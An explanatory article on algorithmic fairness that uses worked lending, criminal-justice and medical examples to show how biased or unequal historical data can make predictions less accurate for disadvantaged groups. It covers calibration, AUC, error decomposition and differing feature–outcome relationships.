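# Why training data from an unequal past can yield worse predictions for disadvantaged groups

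## What it means for a prediction to be worse for one group

A predictive model is a statistical rule that estimates something unknown about a person from facts already on file. Banks use such models to judge who will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to judge who should have a screening test. A computer program searches past records for patterns that connect the facts on file with what happened later, and the model applies those patterns to new people. Past injustice can affect the records, and predictions may then be less accurate for members of a disadvantaged group than for everyone else. This can happen without anyone intending it. Several separate mechanisms can cause it, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

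Suppose a lender holds records of past borrowers from two groups: A, which is better off, and B, which employers and schools treated badly for generations. These records are the *training data*. Each contains *features*, the recorded facts that a model uses to predict, such as income and earlier missed payments. The *outcome* the lender wants to predict is default within two years. Each record contains the *recorded outcome*, or *label*, which can differ from the actual outcome because a clerk may enter a default wrongly or not at all. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who default. The *feature–outcome relationship* is how the chance of default changes with the features, and it may differ between A and B.

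A *pooled model* is a single model that the lender fits to everybody's records together. A *group-blind* model leaves group membership out of the features, and a *group-aware* model includes it. American credit scores are group-blind, since credit bureaus may not use race, income, address or even age (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026, *Credit Access in the United States*). *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best group-blind model matches the best group-aware one if membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features carry. If membership does add information, a group-aware model should predict better.

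### Errors, ranking and calibration

In the plainest sense, a prediction is worse for a group when it is wrong for more of its members. Suppose a lender estimates each applicant's risk of default and refuses everyone above a cutoff. A "positive" here is a prediction of default, so a refused applicant who would have repaid is a false positive, and an approved applicant who defaults is a false negative. The *false positive rate* is the share refused among applicants who would repay, and the *false negative rate* is the share approved among those who would default.

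Both rates depend on the cutoff, so researchers also use a measure that doesn't need one, the *AUC* ("area under the curve"). *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that if we pick at random one person who had the outcome and one who did not, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the higher risk to the person who had it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A lower AUC for group B means the model is worse at telling defaulters from repayers in that group.

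*Calibration* concerns the level of predicted risks, not how they rank people. A model is calibrated for a group if, among members with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% go on to have the outcome. If it is poorly calibrated, its predicted risks are systematically too high or too low. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example based on survey data from 18,000 American adults. Its diabetes model used age and body mass index but not race or ethnicity, and it underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1.15% had diabetes at a rate close to 2%. Since screening is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.5%, a doctor following the model would wrongly leave these patients unscreened. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening from which they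 could expect to benefit, while about 9% of White patients would be screened even though their risk was too low to justify it. Adding race and ethnicity to the model removed these systematic errors.

A model can rank people well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse, so *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends assessing both. It notes that studies report calibration less often. Both can also be hard to check for a small group. Early recommendations were to include at least 100 to 200 people in the rarer outcome category. If 5% of a group defaults, a lender would need 2,000 to 4,000 borrowers from that group alone, and it may not have that many.

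### Calibrated for a group, and still unable to rank it

Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 borrowers from each group, all of whom received loans, so it knows who defaulted. The default rate is 20% in both groups.

| Predicted risk | Group A: borrowers | Group A: defaults | Group B: borrowers | Group B: defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 500 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 16% | 0 | 0 | 500 | 80 |
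| 20% | 300 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 24% | 0 | 0 | 500 | 120 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |

Every row is perfectly calibrated, but the scores rank A's borrowers much better than B's. Of A's defaulters, 60% are in the top band, 30% in the middle and 10% at the bottom. For A's repayers, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. A random defaulter from A therefore ranks above a random repayer from A with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.72 and ties with probability 0.21. Counting a tie as half, the AUC is about 0.83. The same calculation for B gives 0.56, not much better than the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

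The effect on B depends on the cutoff. If the lender approves only borrowers with a predicted risk below 10%, it lends to half of A and to nobody in B, although 800 of B's 1,000 borrowers would repay. The false positive rate is then 40% for A and 100% for B. If it approves everyone below 30%, it lends to all of B, and the false positive rate falls to 10% for A and zero for B. The model is still no better at distinguishing B's borrowers from one another, and both groups' AUCs are unchanged.

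*Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) gives an extreme version of the example, in which a lender's scores are perfect for one group and 50% for everyone in the other. If the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment, it approves every creditworthy member of the first group and no one in the second, even though half of the second group is creditworthy. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could do this deliberately by scoring applicants on their neighbourhood alone and ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. They liken this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by district.

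Worse predictions for a group do not always lead to worse treatment. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a hypothetical court tool that sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40% but gives every white defendant 20%. With a detention cutoff of, say, 30%, the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones, even though the tool's predictions are worse for white defendants.

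Garg and colleagues give two possible reasons why one group's scores cluster around the middle. Its members may really be harder to predict, or information about them may have been lost before the score was computed. They concede that telling these reasons apart, which requires splitting the error into parts, can be difficult and perhaps impossible.

### Lower scores and unequal false positive rates

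A group can have a lower average score without its predictions being worse. A model may predict more defaults in B simply because B has more defaults. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) makes this distinction by separating "outcome disparity", where the predictions depart from some ideal distribution, from "error disparity", where the gap between prediction and truth is larger for some people than for others.

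American credit scores show why the distinction matters. Bakker and colleagues linked the credit files of over 25 million people to census and tax records. In 2020 the average score on VantageScore 4.0, a widely used scale from 300 to 850, was 719 for White Americans and 621 for Black Americans. That gap alone is no evidence of inaccuracy. The test is what happened to people with the *same* score, and among borrowers at 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, against 47% of White borrowers. So the score is miscalibrated by race, but in the direction that few would guess from the averages: it understates the risk of Black borrowers as a group. (VantageScore's own analysis found no such gap. It inferred race from ZIP codes, and Bakker and colleagues, who reproduced the result, trace the disagreement mainly to that shortcut.)

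Yet reliable Black borrowers also lose out. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, reports from the same project that 25-year-old Black consumers who repaid without a blemish both before and after being scored have credit scores averaging over 30 points lower than those of White consumers with equally clean records. Fixing the first problem would tend to make this one worse. Bakker and colleagues estimate that adding the predictive information in race would widen the average Black–White gap from 100 points to about 130.

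Unequal false positive rates also need careful interpretation, because different base rates alone can produce them. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable, because reoffending rates differed between the two groups and a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both.

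The derivation is short. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of people flagged as high-risk who do reoffend. Out of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the tool flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. For each correctly flagged person there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the *N*(1 − *p*) who do not reoffend gives

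$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If a tool's positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend) is the same in two groups but their overall reoffending rates differ, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same. In the records that Chouldechova used, covering 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that in both groups 60% of flagged people reoffend and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders. The false positive rate is then 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, even though a high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups.

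Equal false positive rates do not show that a model predicts equally well for two groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted a model of violent reoffending to the Broward County data. Its AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones, although Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. They then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal only once the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57.

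These figures do not rule out every criticism of COMPAS, because they count rearrests rather than crimes, and rearrest may itself be a skewed label. AUC adjusts for base rates, but it still depends on how varied a group's members are. Pfohl and colleagues also show that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when groups differ in their circumstances. A gap in AUC is therefore a reason to look for a cause, but does not identify the cause.

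### How the past reaches the records

Exclusion and unequal treatment can affect a model through people's circumstances, through the number of their records, or through the quality of those records.

Unequal treatment can affect people's circumstances before anyone records them. Corbett-Davies and Goel recount that in 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which drastically limited the eligibility of Black employees. The US Supreme Court later found that the rule had little to do with job performance. A worker held back by the rule would have had a lower wage when later applying for a loan, and the lender would have recorded that wage correctly. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the failure of the Freedman's Savings Bank, founded in the last weeks of the Civil War for formerly enslaved people, could have shaped financial behaviour for generations,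 though they call the idea only suggestive.

Predictions can be worse for a group that has fewer records in the training data. One example is software that labels the grammatical role of each word in a sentence. Much of it was trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the 1980s and 1990s, written mostly by middle-aged white men, and Shah and colleagues report that such software is most accurate on text by people like them. This example is stronger evidence that a narrow set of writers affects accuracy than it is of why the set was narrow. Disadvantaged groups do not always have fewer records. Bakker and colleagues found that 94% of Black Americans have a credit file by age 30, compared with 91% of the whole population, and that Black 30-year-olds have about 10 accounts on file, compared with 11 for White 30-year-olds.

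Data can be poor even where records are plentiful. American police have arrested Black and white people at different rates for the same offences, particularly minor drug crimes, so an arrest record is an uneven measure of conduct. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found that a widely used credit score misclassifies many borrowers, and that a machine-learning model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled low-quality data better.

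In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman (2020) divides these cases into two kinds. "Accuracy-affecting injustice" makes the data wrong, as when biased managers rate women lower than men who do the job equally well, and an employer then trains a hiring model on the ratings. Hellman also includes unrepresentative data in this category, such as a set of photographs with few Black faces, if injustice explains why there are so few. "Nonaccuracy-affecting injustice" changes the facts, which the data then record correctly, as when discrimination lowers a worker's pay and the payroll record shows the lower pay.

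Better record-keeping can correct inaccurate data, but Hellman (2023) stresses that it does not help when the data accurately record the effects of injustice. She also argues that a decision based on accurate data can compound the original wrong, a moral claim that does not depend on any error in prediction. But accurate records of unjust facts can also lead to error. An applicant whose wage has been held down by discrimination may be a steadier worker than one who earns the same wage but never faced discrimination. If their other features match, a group-blind model gives both applicants the same risk, and it can be wrong about each of them even when all their records are accurate.

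## Three sources of a gap in accuracy

A model can mispredict people's outcomes because the available features do not fully determine those outcomes, because the model is too rigid to follow the patterns in the data, or because it learned from too few records. Statisticians have long divided prediction error this way, and *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) applied the division to the gap in accuracy between two groups. Most earlier research had tried to close such gaps by constraining the model, which often made it less accurate. Chen and colleagues argued for first checking whether more records or better features would close the gap.

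### The decomposition

The division is simplest for squared error. Suppose a lender's model predicts a risk of default between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The squared error is the square of the difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. Its average over many people is the *Brier score*, and lower is better.

Imagine that the lender could draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and fit the model again to each. Take a member of some group, with outcome *Y*. Let *b* be the best possible prediction, which is the true default rate among members of the group with the same features. Let *f* be the prediction of a model fitted to one training set, and *m* the average of the predictions from all the training sets. Averaged over the group's members and over training sets, the error is

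$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-b)^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(b-m)^2\big]}_{\text{model bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-m)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The *irreducible error* remains even if the lender knows every true default rate, because two applicants with identical files can behave differently. It is irreducible only for a given set of features, so adding a feature can lower it. *Model bias* is the error that persists however often the lender refits the model. Bias here doesn't mean prejudice. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has model bias, and so does a group-blind model that must give one score to people whose risks differ by group. *Variance* measures how much predictions change from one training set to the next, and tends to be large when a flexible model learns from few records. The three parts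 add up exactly because outcomes average *b* and predictions average *m*, so the cross-products average to zero.

Subtracting group A's error from group B's gives the gap:

$$\text{gap}=(\text{Irr}_B-\text{Irr}_A)+(\text{Bias}_B-\text{Bias}_A)+(\text{Var}_B-\text{Var}_A).$$

The differences can have opposite signs, so two groups may have the same total error for quite different reasons.

Suppose the lender's only feature is whether an applicant has ever missed a payment, and half of each group has missed one. In group A, the default rate is 5% among people who have never missed a payment and 35% among those who have. In group B, the rates are 15% and 25%, so a missed payment is a weaker warning sign there. The base rate of default is 20% in both groups. The training data contain 180 borrowers from A and 20 from B.

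A person with true risk *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the irreducible error. For A, the average of 0.05 × 0.95 and 0.35 × 0.65 is 0.1375, and the same calculation for B gives 0.1575. A pooled, group-blind model predicts the default rate of all past borrowers with the same payment history. Nine in ten of them come from A, so the model predicts 6% and 34%. These predictions are off by one percentage point for A and nine for B, so the squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.0081. The alternative is a separate model for each group.

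| Part of the error | Pooled model: A | Pooled model: B | Separate models: A | Separate models: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 0.1375 | 0.1575 | 0.1375 | 0.1575 |
| Model bias | 0.0001 | 0.0081 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.0158 |
| Total | 0.1390 | 0.1670 | 0.1390 | 0.1733 |

Separate models remove the bias, but B's model is then trained on only 20 borrowers. The added variance is larger than the bias it replaced, so the gap widens from 0.028 to 0.034. With 2,000 borrowers in the same proportions, separate models instead lower B's error, from 0.166 with the pooled model to 0.159. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that separate models raised the error rates of both groups because each model had less data to learn from.

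Limited data can also raise one group's error and lower the other's when both share a model, even if the overall error barely changes. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) shows this for squared error.

For yes-or-no predictions, the three parts do not simply add up. If most of the refitted models would wrongly refuse a certain applicant, instability reduces the error because some of the models approve the loan, so the variance for that applicant is subtracted. The irreducible part is also multiplied by a weight that depends on how often the model's prediction matches the best possible one, so it no longer depends on the data alone. Chen and colleagues prove weighted versions of the decomposition for the overall error rate and for false positive and false negative rates.

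An analyst can estimate variance by refitting the model to resampled records, but irreducible error and model bias are difficult to estimate when there are many features. Without assumptions about the data, no estimate of irreducible error is sure to converge on the right value. Comparing two models is easier because, under squared error, the irreducible part is the same for both and cancels out. *FairTree* (2026), an auditing method, uses a rule of thumb. It attributes a gap to bias if the groups differ at least 1.5 times as much in bias as in variance, and to variance in the reverse case.

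### Gaps that no model can close

In the lending example, even perfect knowledge of every default rate leaves an error of 0.1375 for A and 0.1575 for B. Chen and colleagues prove more generally (Proposition 1) that if irreducible error differs between two groups, no model has the same expected error for both unless it uses new information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. For the total errors to be equal, differences in bias and variance would have to offset the difference in irreducible error, but the best possible model has no bias or variance.

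The example shows how much accuracy a lender can lose by equalizing the two groups' errors. A group-aware lender could give B's applicants their true risks and make A's scores less accurate by setting them at about 19% and 21% instead of 5% and 35%. A group-blind lender can equalize the errors only by giving every applicant the same score, which means ignoring payment history. If that score is 20%, both groups have an error of 0.16. For B, that is slightly lower than the error under the pooled model, but higher than the 0.1575 that accurate scores would give.

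*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) distinguishes "group-balanced" features from "skewed" ones, which helps to predict when equalising errors reduces accuracy this much. Features are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best model. Models with equal errors then lie between the two groups' best models, and moving towards them lowers one group's error but raises the other's. Features are skewed if one group has the lower error even under the other's best model. The features in the lending example are skewed, because A's error is 0.1475 and B's is 0.1575 under the group-blind model that is best for B. From that model, a group-blind lender can equalise the errors only by raising both.

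Real models usually have some bias and variance, and reducing these may narrow a gap without harming anyone, so Proposition 1 does not justify every gap. Chen and colleagues think adding error on purpose makes sense only when a model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure any further features. They consider it unethical to equalise errors by randomising predictions in clinical tasks, such as scoring how ill a patient is.

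*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) estimated the highest accuracy that any model could reach under a given fairness requirement with unlimited data and computing power. On standard datasets with enough records, the best existing methods came close to this limit, so a better algorithm could add little. The limit fell when the groups had different patterns of missing data, and no choice of algorithm can reverse that drop.

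### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tested their approach on three datasets, using a single group-blind model for each. The first dataset held census records of 32,561 American adults. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 38.8% of the men who earned more than that and 44.8% of the women who did. These false negative rates have margins of error of 2.6 and 6.4 percentage points, so the difference could be partly chance.

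Other measures were better for women. The false positive rate was 0.111 for men and 0.033 for women, and the Brier score was 0.13 for men and 0.06 for women. The income cutoff explains much of this difference. *Retiring Adult* (2021) points out that the cutoff of 50,000 dollars was at the 89th percentile of women's incomes in 1994, so a model that placed every woman below the cutoff would be right almost nine times in ten. This makes the dataset an unusual test case, since models more often perform worse for historically disadvantaged groups.

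When the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap in false negative rates shrank by 40%. Chen and colleagues extended the trend to unlimited data and estimated that a gap of 0.04 would remain. For false positive rates, they estimated a remaining gap of 0.08, about the same as the gap they had already measured, so more records of the same kind would not narrow it. Their estimates of irreducible error also suggest that a gap would remain. One method gave a range of 0.10 to 0.19 for men and 0.04 to 0.07 for women.

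Chen and colleagues also looked for the groups in which the gap was widest. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women but only 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of the high-earning women and 46.1% of the men. They suggest, without having tested it, that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might help.

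A gap measured on a single trained model may also be an accident of its training set. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, refitted models on 101 resampled versions of the same training data. With random forests on the COMPAS records, nearly a quarter of defendants received predictions that amounted to a coin flip. The researchers then used the majority prediction for each person, and made no prediction where the models' results differed too much. The gaps in error rates nearly vanished on most standard datasets, but not on the census data or one other. However, the error rates exclude people without a prediction, and for random forests on the COMPAS records, the simplest version of the method would leave out almost half of the defendants. A more elaborate version leaves out fewer.

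Chen and colleagues' second dataset covered 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The model used the words in clinical notes from the first 48 hours to predict who would die in hospital, with an AUC of 0.81. Predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up only about 3% of the sample, while White patients made up 71%. They were least accurate for the group labelled "Other". Mortality explains part of this, since 18.4% of the "Other" group died and outcomes are harder to predict when they are more evenly split. It doesn't explain why Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates, because their mortality was almost the same, at 10.9% and 10.3%.

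More training data reduced the error for every group and narrowed some of the gaps. Chen and colleagues then sorted the notes by topic and found much larger differences within some topics than overall. In notes about cancer, the error rate ranged from 0.12 for Hispanic patients to 0.30 for the "Other" group, with White patients at 0.19 and Black patients at 0.25. The researchers estimated that more records would not reduce the error for cancer patients, and recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories. The figures for the smallest groups are uncertain. Only 832 patients were Hispanic, each test set included a fifth of them, and few of those would have had cancer.

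Searches for poorly predicted subgroups have found similar differences elsewhere. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports on a model that checked 223,228 chest X-rays for enlarged hearts. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across categories in the patients' records, and from 0.61 to 0.90 across subgroups that an algorithm found.

The last of the three datasets contained 13,244 book reviews, used to predict star ratings from the text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Chen and colleagues then kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to an equal number. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, so collecting more reviews of women's books could remove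 the gap.

This is their clearest case of a gap that more data would close, but their estimates of irreducible error are hard to believe. Extending the trend to unlimited data gave about 0.001 for both groups, which would mean that the text of a review almost entirely determines its star rating. Their own test on artificial data showed how unreliable such extrapolation can be. If the two groups were equally predictable, it would also be strange for the error to be so much lower on women's books than on men's with equal numbers of reviews.

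### Doing worse than necessary, or facing a harder task

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) uses the decomposition to distinguish two reasons a model may perform poorly for a group. The model may perform worse than it could, because of bias and variance, or the group may be harder to predict, because of irreducible error. Changing the group's share of the training data can affect only bias and variance. If the group is harder to predict, doctors need different or better measurements.

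Predictions for a group can improve even when its share of the training data falls. When Petersen and colleagues trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, a larger share of women slightly improved predictions for both sexes, although the number of men fell. They suggest that this can happen when the same pattern holds in both groups but is noisier in one, because the model then learns more from the less noisy group's examples.

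A task can be harder for a group because the group's measurements are less clear or because an unrecorded factor matters more in that group. Fluctuating hormone levels, for instance, affect some diagnoses more in women than in men. Petersen and colleagues gave chest X-rays as an example of less clear measurements. Earlier researchers had found that models detected collapsed lungs less well in women than in men, even when trained only on women. Breast tissue partly obscures the lungs, which seemed a plausible explanation for the gap.

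Later tests did not support this explanation. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?* (2023), Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, including Petersen, cropped out the lower two fifths of each image to remove the breasts. The gap between men and women remained. Detection was also better for men in one large dataset, NIH, but better for women in another, CheXpert, a reversal that a fixed anatomical difference should not produce.

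*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the gap to chest drains, the tubes used to treat a collapsed lung. The models had learned to treat a drain as a sign of the disease. In CheXpert, drains appeared in about half of the X-rays with a collapsed lung for both sexes. Among X-rays without a collapsed lung, they appeared in 23.0% for men and 14.7% for women. A rule based only on the presence of a drain would therefore have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. When Olesen and colleagues balanced the test data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in the models' AUC was no longer statistically significant. They note that differences in other illnesses might also play a part.

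A gap that persists when the group makes up most of the training data is therefore weak evidence that the group is harder to predict. The example also shows a limit of the decomposition, which takes the dataset as given. In these data, a drain helps to predict a collapsed lung, so using it lowers the measured error. But it is of little use for diagnosing untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

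### Unequal results from the best possible model

Pfohl and colleagues showed that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups that differ in their features, their base rates or the relationship between features and outcome.

A gap can arise even when features relate to outcomes in the same way in both groups. Suppose that in both A and B, the default rate is 5% among people who have not missed a payment and 35% among those who have, but that 20% of A and 60% of B have missed one. A model that predicts these rates exactly has a mean squared error of 0.084 for A and 0.156 for B, because B has more people who have missed a payment, and their outcomes are harder to predict.

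Pfohl and colleagues recommend a fairer comparison. They reweight the whole population until its features match those of the group in question, then compare its error with the group's. In this example, reweighting the population so that 60% have missed a payment gives an error of 0.156, the same as B's. The mix of features therefore accounts for the whole gap. The gap may still be harmful, because B may have missed more payments as a result of past mistreatment.

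They tried this on Californian census data from 2013 to 2018, comparing racial and ethnic groups. For predicting whether people earned over $50,000, differences in features explained much of the performance gaps, and adding race and ethnicity to the model helped only a little. For predicting whether people on low incomes had public health insurance, differences in features generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

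A bad model can pass this test too. If features relate to the outcome in the same way in every group, a group-blind model that assigns scores at random does equally badly for people with the same features in any group, so reweighting removes the gap. The comparison cannot be used to detect that a model fits a group poorly because it was trained on too few records from that group. Pfohl and colleagues leave it to future work to separate errors due to limited data from errors that even the best model would make.

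### When the records themselves mislead

Every comparison so far assumes that the test records represent the people the model is meant for. Selection bias breaks this assumption, and its effect depends on what determines who enters the data. If selection depends only on features the model uses, the best model for the selected people is still the best model for everyone, although its average accuracy may differ between the two populations. If selection depends on both the outcome and the group, the model can misestimate risk by different amounts in different groups.

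In one of their simulations, Pfohl and colleagues used this kind of selection. The data kept 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of people with it in one group and 25% in the other. Among people in the remaining data whose true risk is 20%, the outcome rate is 13.5% in the first group and 7.2% in the second. A model fitted to these records predicts those rates, and it looks perfectly calibrated for both groups on test records selected in the same way. The model understates risk for both groups, and far more for the second, but no one could detect this from the data.

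Wrongly recorded outcomes cause a similar problem. Chen and colleagues explicitly left historical bias in labels out of their analysis. Petersen and colleagues explain that purely random recording errors lower a model's measured accuracy for a group, but the model may still learn the right pattern and be more accurate than it appears. Systematic errors bias the model relative to the true outcome, and a test on records with the same errors cannot detect that bias.

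Suppose 30% of a group has an illness and doctors record only half of the cases. A model that learns from the records predicts a 15% risk for the group. Its squared error against the recorded outcomes is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, and all of it appears irreducible. Against the true outcomes, the error is about 0.23, of which 0.21 is irreducible and 0.02 is model bias. The faulty records therefore make the group look easier to predict than it is. More records of the same kind would only bring the model's prediction closer to 15%.

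## When the same feature predicts differently in different groups

Even accurate and plentiful records can mislead a pooled model if a feature predicts one thing in group A and something else in group B. To define this exactly, let *r* be the average outcome among members of group *g* who have features *x*:

$$r_g(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,\;G=g].$$

If the outcome is default, this is the default rate among members of the group with the same file. The feature–outcome relationship differs between A and B if these rates differ for some *x* that occurs in both groups. A group's base rate is the average of its rates, weighted by how common each file is:

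$$\text{base rate}_g=\sum_x P(X=x\mid G=g)\;r_g(x).$$

Two groups can therefore have different base rates because the relationship between features and outcome differs or because the groups have different mixes of features. Suppose the lender's only feature is whether an applicant holds a trade certificate. The table compares group A with three possible versions of group B.

| Group | Share with certificate | Default rate with it | Default rate without it | Base rate |
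|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| B, with fewer certificates | 25% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| B, where certificates predict nothing | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B, with higher risk throughout | 50% | 15% | 35% | 25% |

If B differs from A only in having fewer certificates, a pooled model can predict a default rate of 10% for people with a certificate and 30% for people without one, and be right for both groups, however few of the records come from B. If certificates predict nothing in B, the pooled model will be wrong about B, even though the groups have the same base rate and the same share of certificates. Statisticians call this a difference in *slope*, because the outcome changes more strongly with the feature in one group than in the other. If risk is higher throughout B, a certificate still lowers the default rate by 20 percentage points in both groups, but B's rates are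 five points above A's. This is a difference in *intercept*. B's base rate is 25% in both the first and third cases, and the lender can tell them apart only by comparing people in A and B who have the same features.

### How unequal treatment changes what a feature predicts

Suppose employers hired certificate holders in group A as electricians but gave everyone in group B labouring jobs, whatever their qualifications. A certificate would then raise income only in A, so it would predict repayment only in A, even though every record is correct. If the certificate matters only because of the job it leads to, recording each applicant's job would remove the difference, since applicants with the same job would default at the same rate in both groups. Whether a feature predicts differently in different groups therefore depends on which other features the model has.

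Discrimination can also make a feature more informative. If a college required much higher marks to admit members of B than members of A, a degree would be stronger evidence of ability in B, and a pooled model would underrate B's graduates. So we can't infer which way the model will err just from knowing that a group was mistreated. Random errors in the records can also weaken a feature's apparent effect in one group.

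*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which the majority steers its bright students into finance and a small minority steers its bright students into mathematics. Suppose there are 9,000 majority students and 1,000 minority students, a tenth of each group is bright, and only the bright ones study these subjects. A rule that selects finance students finds 900 of the 1,000 bright students, which looks like a good result, but it misses all 100 in the minority.

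Chang and colleagues built a tool that searches for subgroups in which a model relies unusually heavily or lightly on some feature. In the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, the number of prior convictions mattered much more to the model's predictions for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training data. The model was only about 1% less accurate for this subgroup than overall. A separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy by 7% and cut the false positive rate by 7.5%. The researchers suggest that different policing of these men may have distorted the count of convictions or the record of reoffending. But they measured how much a fitted model relies on a feature, rather than how the outcome varies with it. The result therefore doesn't prove that the relationship differs in this subgroup, though it is a reason to investigate.

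### One slope for two groups

A pooled model that must use one slope for everybody will fit a compromise between the groups' slopes, and the larger group has more influence on it. Suppose a model uses one feature, *x*, to predict how far a person's later income will be above or below average. In both groups, *x* has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the average outcome is 0. The outcome rises by 2 for each unit of *x* in A but does not change with *x* in B, and 90% of the records come from A.

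If the pooled slope is *b* and a group's true slope is β, the prediction for a member of that group is off by (*b* − β)*x*, apart from the irreducible error. Squaring this and averaging over the group gives (*b* − β)², because the variance of *x* is 1. The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the slope that minimises the average over all the records:

$$0.9\,(b-2)^2+0.1\,(b-0)^2.$$

The minimum is at *b* = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The added squared error is (1.8 − 2)² = 0.04 for A and (1.8 − 0)² = 3.24 for B, which is 81 times as large. This error is model bias, so collecting more records in the same proportions would not reduce it. B would be better off if the model ignored the feature and predicted 0 for everyone, because that would add no error for B.

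The lender could try to help B by collecting more of B's records or giving them more weight. The last column of the table shows the average added error in a population that is still 90% A.

| Share of training records from B | Pooled slope | Added error: A | Added error: B | Average in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
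| 90% | 0.2 | 3.24 | 0.04 | 2.92 |

With equal numbers from each group, the pooled slope is 1 and the added error is 1 for each group. Rebalancing lowers B's error but raises A's, because the true slopes are 2 apart and moving the pooled slope closer to one moves it further from the other. The average error in the population rises from 0.36 to 1, though equal numbers may still be the better choice if large errors for B are especially harmful. A group-aware model can avoid this compromise if it allows each group its own slope. Giving B only its own intercept would change nothing here, because the groups have the same average.

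Selection rates can hide the problem. If an employer picks everyone with *x* above 1, it picks about 16% of each group. The people it picks from A have outcomes about 3 above the average, while the people it picks from B have outcomes no better than the rest of B.

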